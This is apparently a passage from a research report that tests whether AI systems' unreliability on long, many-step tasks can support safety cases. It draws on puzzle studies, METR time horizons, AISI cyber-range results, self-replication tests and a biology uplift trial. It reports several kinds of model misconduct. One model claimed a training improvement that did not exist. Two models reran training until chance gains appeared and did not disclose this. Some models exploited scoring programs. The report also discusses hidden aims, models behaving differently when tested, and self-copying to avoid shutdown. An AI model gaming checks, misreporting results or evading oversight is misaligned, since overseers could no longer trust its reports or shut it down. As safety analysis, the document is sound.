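| Pieces on each side | Moves | Separate steps | Separate steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
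| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting failed on the longer puzzles because the model's errors were concentrated in a handful of moves, which it got wrong more than half the time. It was almost never wrong on the rest. On the moves it usually gets wrong, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the model has a 40% chance of getting a move right, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead selects it less than 2% of the time.

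Pushkin and Abbé designed LEAD to help the model detect such errors. The system first samples several separate answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they differ, the model generates eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a vote on the move these sequences make at the disputed point. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct the mistake. LEAD can't catch an error that all the first answers share.

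The difficult moves varied a good deal between models, so a second model might get past a move where the first was stuck. GPT-5.2 also did better on the longer puzzles when it could make several moves in one answer, because a correct first move tended to be followed by other correct moves. Its earlier output could therefore help it as well as mislead it.

If a model nearly always gets a particular step wrong, retrying is unlikely to get it through the task, much as if it lacked a necessary skill. A developer relying on this for safety would have to know which step it is and show that no other model, tool or person could do it instead.

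### Random and systematic failure

The difference between random and consistent errors also matters for what an AI system might do without anyone's help. To pursue a harmful aim over several weeks, a system has to take many actions that serve that aim. If its failures are random, as they are taken to be in an unreliability argument, they will seldom combine to serve any one aim. But a system might also consistently pursue the wrong aim. Its developers would call that a failure, yet the system would be carrying out a long task competently, and an argument from accumulated slips would give no reason to think it safe.

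Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They asked models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. They divided the error into bias (how far the average answer is from the right one) and variance (how much the answers differ from each other). Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance / (bias² + variance). It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

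The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were less consistent in attempts of above-median length than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. The effect of model size varied. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

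In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's measure of incoherence gives the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. An unreliability argument depends on the amount. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.40, half of it variance, and another has a total error of 0.01, nine tenths of it variance. The second counts as more incoherent, but its variance is only 0.009, compared with 0.20 for the first, so it is far more likely to finish a long task.

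RobertM also pointed out that bias can come from a lack of ability. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry may not know any chemistry, and the measure can't distinguish this model from one that misleads on purpose. In the comments, one of the study's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The team then revised its blog post.

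Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, defended the rest. He argued that developers work to reduce total error and put no real effort into changing the mix of bias and variance, so it is still worth asking what the remaining failures look like. He added that a hidden aim would show up as bias, since the model would steer towards the same wrong outcome each time. That is true only if the model acts on the aim during the test, because a model that suspects a test and answers correctly adds neither bias nor variance.

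Two further objections concern the finding about length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one, so the pattern might come mostly from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

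Even if the finding holds, it supports the unreliability argument more for some threats than for others. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Random errors may therefore be a bigger obstacle for an AI system that has to get a long plan right the first time than for a person who can retry.

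### From puzzles to open-ended work

A puzzle lets researchers check every move exactly, which is rarely possible in open-ended work. But puzzles can make models look less capable than they are. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed from its first error, even if the model later corrected its total. Most of these experiments also didn't let models use tools.

Puzzles can also make models look more capable. Someone breaking into a network has to work out the next step without a list of words to supply it. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Length is only part of what makes a puzzle hard. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) ties the limit on what a model can learn to how fast the solution grows, how many moves are available, and how local their effects are.

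Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs outside puzzles. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic tests and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The team cautions that people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was correct.

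A single success on a puzzle can refute a general claim that models can't sustain long chains of steps, as solving the million-move tower did. A failure is much weaker evidence, because it may depend on the model, the prompt or the lack of tools. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and a developer can't assume that newer ones have the same weaknesses. But the method of planting errors is easy to reuse. A developer who argues in a safety case that an agent rarely recovers from its mistakes could test this by planting mistakes in the agent's history and letting it carry on with a realistic task.

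## Trend data: how long a task models can finish

METR's time horizons are the main evidence on how long a piece of practical work a model can finish and how fast that length is increasing. Puzzles with equal steps show only how models fail as a chain of steps grows. The time horizons bear on whether an unreliability argument can last through its deployment window, and METR's repeated runs help show whether models fail through random slips.

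### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that marks attempts as pass or fail. The set it introduced in early 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. METR wants each task to be a connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

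METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. One very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than it distorts an ordinary average. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study from Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. The people METR times are new to the projects, so someone who knew a project well would probably be faster.

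Next, METR connects the model to tools through a scaffold, adjusts this setup on a small, separate set of tasks, and runs the model several times on every task in the main set. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. A METR note on the statistics gives a formula that puts the chance of success on a task of length t at

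1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% horizon is h, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. A larger β brings the two horizons closer together.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to fit the curves, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

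### From minutes to a working week

METR published its first results in March 2025, based on 170 tasks. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR calculated that if the trend continued, in under five years agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. The table shows the longer horizons of some later models.

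| Model | When METR's estimate appeared | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The o3 and GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (2025) and were recorded when GPT-5 came out. METR's estimates change a little as it revises its work, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts o3 at around 110 minutes. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a newer set of tasks, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

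The pace increased over this period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR released its larger task set in early 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that the new estimates confirmed the faster trend. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

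Even forecasters who followed the data closely underestimated how fast models would improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, she called that forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

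According to Faisal, METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow about 3.2-fold over a six-month deployment window and about tenfold in a year. At the original doubling time of seven months, they would grow 3.3-fold in a year.

The update also added open-ended AI research tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics,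 and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

A safety argument based on this weakness would be different from one based on unreliability. Grading an argument doesn't take hundreds of steps, so a model that does it badly probably lacks judgment rather than losing track partway through. A developer making this safety argument would have to show that the harm requires such judgment and that the attacker can't supply it. Much of a network intrusion, for instance, gives quick feedback, so it may require less of this judgment.

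### Testing the half-life model

Ord's half-life model assumes a constant risk of failure throughout a task, and predicts that an AI's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, which means GPT-5 was less dependable on short tasks than a constant risk of failure implies.

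The same gap has the opposite implication for very long tasks. If METR's curve holds beyond the tasks METR has tested, GPT-5 would finish an 85-hour task one time in twenty. Under the half-life model, its success rate would fall that low at 10 hours.

However, the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

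Errors in the human times probably also inflate the 50% horizon and depress the 80% horizon. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR could not rule out a much larger or smaller effect. For GPT-5, the correction would bring the ratio to 0.31, close to what the half-life model predicts. It would also cut the length of task that GPT-5 finishes one time in twenty from 85 hours to 19.

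Success rates averaged over many tasks provide little evidence about which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential decay and METR's curve to models' results on mathematical problems. The two fits produced much the same ranking of the models and roughly similar horizons.

Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 had a mixture of successes and failures on only about a third, and it always passed or always failed the rest. If every task of a given length carried the same risk for GPT-5, as the half-life model assumes, each attempt at these tasks would have a 40% to 63% chance of success, and six attempts at one task would all end the same way at most 7% of the time.

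Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated runs on a task agreed far more often than independent runs would. Even after allowing for some tasks being harder than others of the same length, they had to assume that a model's runs on one task tend to succeed or fail together. Some tasks therefore seem to be unusually hard for one model but not for another.

These results count against the idea that all tasks of the same length are equally risky, but are compatible with Zhao's suggestion that each task has its own constant rate.

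### Random slips and tasks a model cannot do

How much protection a low success rate offers depends on whether the model fails randomly or consistently. Suppose an attack has five stages, each about as hard for a model as those tasks were for GPT-5. If the model has an even chance of passing each stage, it completes the attack in one run about 3% of the time. But if it can also tell when a stage has failed and try again, it will eventually get through all five.

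Now suppose that a third of stages always work, a third never work and a third work half the time, and that each attack draws its five stages at random. A single run still succeeds 3% of the time on average. But retrying helps only with attacks that contain no impossible stage, which are about 13% of them. The other 87% fail however often the model tries.

Consistent failure therefore supports the premise that repeated attempts won't help the attacker succeed, but only for attacks that the developer can show include an impossible stage. The developer can't show this with an average success rate, and an attacker who can choose among many attacks has reason to choose from the 13%.

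GPT-5's failures on tasks it sometimes completed may be slips, which an attacker could overcome by retrying. The tasks it always failed offer firmer protection until a new model can do them. A single 50% horizon can't show how much a developer is relying on each kind of failure.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

A 50% horizon is of limited use to anyone who needs dependable work, and readers often ask METR for a 99% figure. METR replies that measuring one would take many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Small flaws in the tasks would also have a large effect, since even a perfect model would score only 99% if one task in a hundred were faulty.

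People may not do much better than that. Research mentioned in METR's note on the statistics suggests that people fail between 0.5% and 1% of trivial tasks. GPT-5's 99% horizon is about two minutes under the half-life model and about 30 seconds under METR's curve. METR has too few suitable tasks to tell which estimate is closer, but it expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

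The more useful figure for an unreliability argument would be the length of task that a model finishes 5% or 1% of the time, but METR publishes neither. Measuring either would require tasks many times longer than the 50% horizon, and no task in the set METR used until the November update takes more than 30 hours.

### Why the earlier tasks failed above 16 hours

The shortage of long tasks eventually affected the 50% horizon too. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model mostly fails. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

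By early 2026, the set contained only 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

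There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result substantially. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a group of five machine-learning tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise in the estimate.

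When a model has nearly saturated a test, the results can still set a lower limit on its capability, but an unreliability argument depends on an upper limit. For Opus 4.6, a cautious developer would have had to plan for a time horizon of 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate. At the pace METR reported in November, horizons take about nine months to grow by that factor.

The much longer tasks in the November update let METR measure again, but they are harder to time. Few people can be hired to spend weeks on a test, so METR must rely more on estimates of how long the work would take. In the earlier set, about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

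### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in late November. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis allowed for the small number of human attempts, failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

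The horizons changed much more. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who finish a hard task tend to be quicker.

An error of this kind barely affects the trend. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and horizons still double in the same number of months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon about four months earlier than METR estimated.

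The doubling time is less reliable if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If METR had done so, a typical expert would need longer for the longest tasks than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than its chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian question another of METR's assumptions, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

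Their two alternative models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures. Some of the horizons that changed most, for models in the 2 to 15 minute range, fell outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also lies in the flat stretch, where a small change in performance can change a horizon a lot. That is another reason not to rely heavily on the ratio of 0.18.

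Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why time and difficulty should keep the same steady relationship for longer tasks. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for models, a model that could finish a week's work might need only a slight improvement to finish a month's. A safety case that extrapolated the earlier trend would then fail well before its planned end. If difficulty instead rose sharply with task length, the developer would have more time than expected.

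METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, and the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even a 35% reduction amounts to little more than two months of progress at the November pace.

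A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In its original study, METR rated how messy each task was, meaning how far it shared the awkward features of real projects. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is old, since the models date from early 2025 or before, but the gap between tests and practice has not closed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 to 41 times those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work.

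METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore can't use a chart of software tasks to determine the length of the cyberattacks or weapons projects a model could complete.

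## Tests of dangerous tasks that need many steps

Developers can't infer from results on software tasks whether a model could complete a cyberattack or help someone make a virus, so evaluators build proxy tasks for each danger. Some proxy tasks cover a single step and others cover the whole chain of steps. The length of the period in which models can pass the single-step tasks but rarely finish the whole chain has varied a good deal between fields.

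### Attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its shorter tests include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

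To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 linked steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs, and it completed 22 steps on average.

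Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected a competitor to take another six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones within a month. Axios reported that it succeeded in two of ten runs, and AISI later reported three.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. It was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial site. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

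| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
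| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones contains weaknesses planted for the model to find. Zero Energy, which AISI made public on 1 December 2026, has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

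The models received an objective and no further guidance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twenty-three successes in a row make it hard to claim that models generally lose track over a long attack.

The test was still easier than many real attacks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off one of the Windows security features for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. It is therefore unclear whether the same models could defeat a company with an alert security team. But a developer who argues that such a team would stop the models is relying on the target's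 defences, which the developer does not control.

### Slips and steps a model cannot pass

The results from these networks only partly fit the theory of accumulated slips. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that one error ended a run. Its success rate of three in ten would then imply a per-step accuracy of about 96%, and the failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. But the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps to bring the overall average to 22. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but the model seems to have had more trouble late in the attack, perhaps because the later steps were harder or because it was running out of its budget of 100 million tokens.

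Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide better evidence that success on single tasks does not guarantee success on a task with many steps. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on single hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, a multi-step test, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

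AISI can't tell from these records whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the comparison as weaker evidence than the results on single tasks, because it has many more tasks than networks.

The cause of failure matters because failed runs can be very cheap. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could pay for about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Those 70 runs might well include a success if DeepSeek's failures are random slips, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

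The sudden change on Zero Energy also looks more like a new skill than a gradual fall in errors. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, available by early October, succeeded every time.

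Suppose Sol's true chance of success was as high as 10% and GPT-6 Astra's as low as 80%. Under the half-life model, that improvement requires a tenfold fall in the error rate, which would take about a year at the pace METR reported in November. A developer who attributed Sol's failures to accumulated slips and used the half-life model to set the safety case's end date would have set it much too late.

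AISI's description of the runs fits this reading. Zorz reports that AISI saw models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier networks.

### The trend in hacking ability

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, using single tasks rather than whole networks and a success rate of 80%. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

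These revisions would have made any end date based on the first estimate too late. Suppose a developer in November 2025 had judged that a model's time horizon could grow fourfold before the model became dangerous. That safety margin would last 16 months at the first rate but only a little over nine at the second, and the next two models were ahead of even that faster schedule.

The tests are also nearly saturated. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, although models do better with more tokens. Even under this limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

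Other measurements also show a jump in the spring of 2026. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A single release can therefore bring more progress than a developer had expected over a six-month deployment window.

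Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, wrote in *CyScenarioBench* that models often did well on single tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. In a later post, *Introducing SOLVE+*, the company wrote that models "can now chain those tasks into full operations" and cited a group of agents that had kept up an intrusion for several days.

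*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in April, after its attacking agent took over every network in the study, including some built for professional and military exercises. The paper argues that networks without active defenders, however complex, are becoming too easy to be useful tests, and proposes adding AI agents that monitor the network and respond to the intruder. Since attackers and defenders would both improve with each new model, the success rate on such a test would depend on both, and a developer could not use a low rate on its own as evidence that the attacking model is incapable.

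### Self-replication

An AI system that copied itself to other computers and kept the copies running could be very hard to switch off. AISI's RepliBench divides self-replication into component tasks and tests models on each. AISI also tracks progress with tests it describes as "simplified self-replication". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that scores in this area were rising fast by December 2025, when AISI published its first trends report.

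A model that scores well on each component may still fail the whole task, because errors add up across the components. The component tests also end after a fixed piece of work, while a system surviving on its own would have to keep paying for its computers and avoiding discovery for as long as it ran.

A low success rate offers less protection with self-replication than in most other areas, because every successful copy can make further attempts. The number of copies tends to grow if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody shuts it down. A system that succeeded in only 5% of its attempts would reach that point if each copy had time for more than 20 attempts. An unreliability argument therefore needs evidence of how many attempts a copy could make, as well as how often those attempts fail.

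### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the difference between doing parts of a task and doing the whole task is mainly the difference between knowledge and practical work. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, and AISI reports that models have far surpassed them. According to Transformer, AISI also found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet.

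*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

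The participants worked alone over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, which together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, and could try each as often as they liked. They received objectives but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). These results are compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the rate.

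Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

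After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

The null result is good evidence against a very large effect, such as the models of mid-2025 turning most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. But a safety case has to allow for the upper end of the interval. If AI multiplied the internet group's success rate by 2.6, about one novice in six would complete the central tasks. The trial also can't show how much AI would help an experienced biologist, a team, or anyone with a model from late 2026.

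The study offers little support for an unreliability argument in particular, because the participants did the long work themselves and could notice when something went wrong. The models' clearest weakness was DNA assembly, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. That is closer to a missing skill than to a slip late in a long task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

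AISI's studies have found that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory work, according to Transformer. This is consistent with the trial, in which four people with AI completed all three central tasks. To measure what AI adds, researchers also need to know how many people would have succeeded without it.

### Research on AI

Developers also test whether models can automate AI research, since a system that could do so might improve its successors faster than people could check them. Models do well when the target is clear and a computer can score the result. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record for the speed of training a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy. Given a fairly vague prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model, according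 to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder test, which required models to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

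GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous reading. But Sol's method made training much slower, and its small improvement seems to have come from techniques the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither write-up made this clear.

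Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, showed signs of having memorised the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best, but only partly reconstructed it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Even when Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 the original paper, the model didn't match the paper's result.

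The models failed even when they had the central idea, but these failures don't clearly support an unreliability argument. The models abandoned a good method after a few bad results and mistook noise for progress. Random slips don't explain this well. These are failures of judgment, which more attempts won't necessarily overcome. The test also involved only one human discovery, and a different one might have been much easier or harder for the models to match.

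Princeton's CRUX project found a similar weakness in July 2026. Its agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. Those researchers then judged the agents' papers and rejected them (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). The agents had managed the engineering but struggled with other essential parts of research. A second model with different scaffolding failed in the same ways, so the problem was not confined to one system.

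Models can also earn a fairly high score for a project without finishing it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This kind of score gives credit for the parts of a job a model got right, so the models did not necessarily complete 65% of the jobs.

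### How long the gap lasted

In hacking, the first complete run of The Last Ones came about a year after a model first completed an expert-level challenge. Within another eight months, models were finishing Zero Energy every time. When Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, it had not yet mastered the individual skills and still failed expert-level challenges about a quarter of the time. An attack on a weakly defended network may not need the hardest skills, and an agent that can't get past one obstacle may find a way around it. Developers who wait for models to saturate tests of single skills before reconsidering an inability argument may therefore be too late.

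In the summer of 2025, models already did better than experts on written biology questions, but in a trial they had no clear effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work. The models in that trial are now more than a year old, so its results can't show whether this gap still exists. For self-replication, scores on component tasks can't show when a model could complete the whole sequence.

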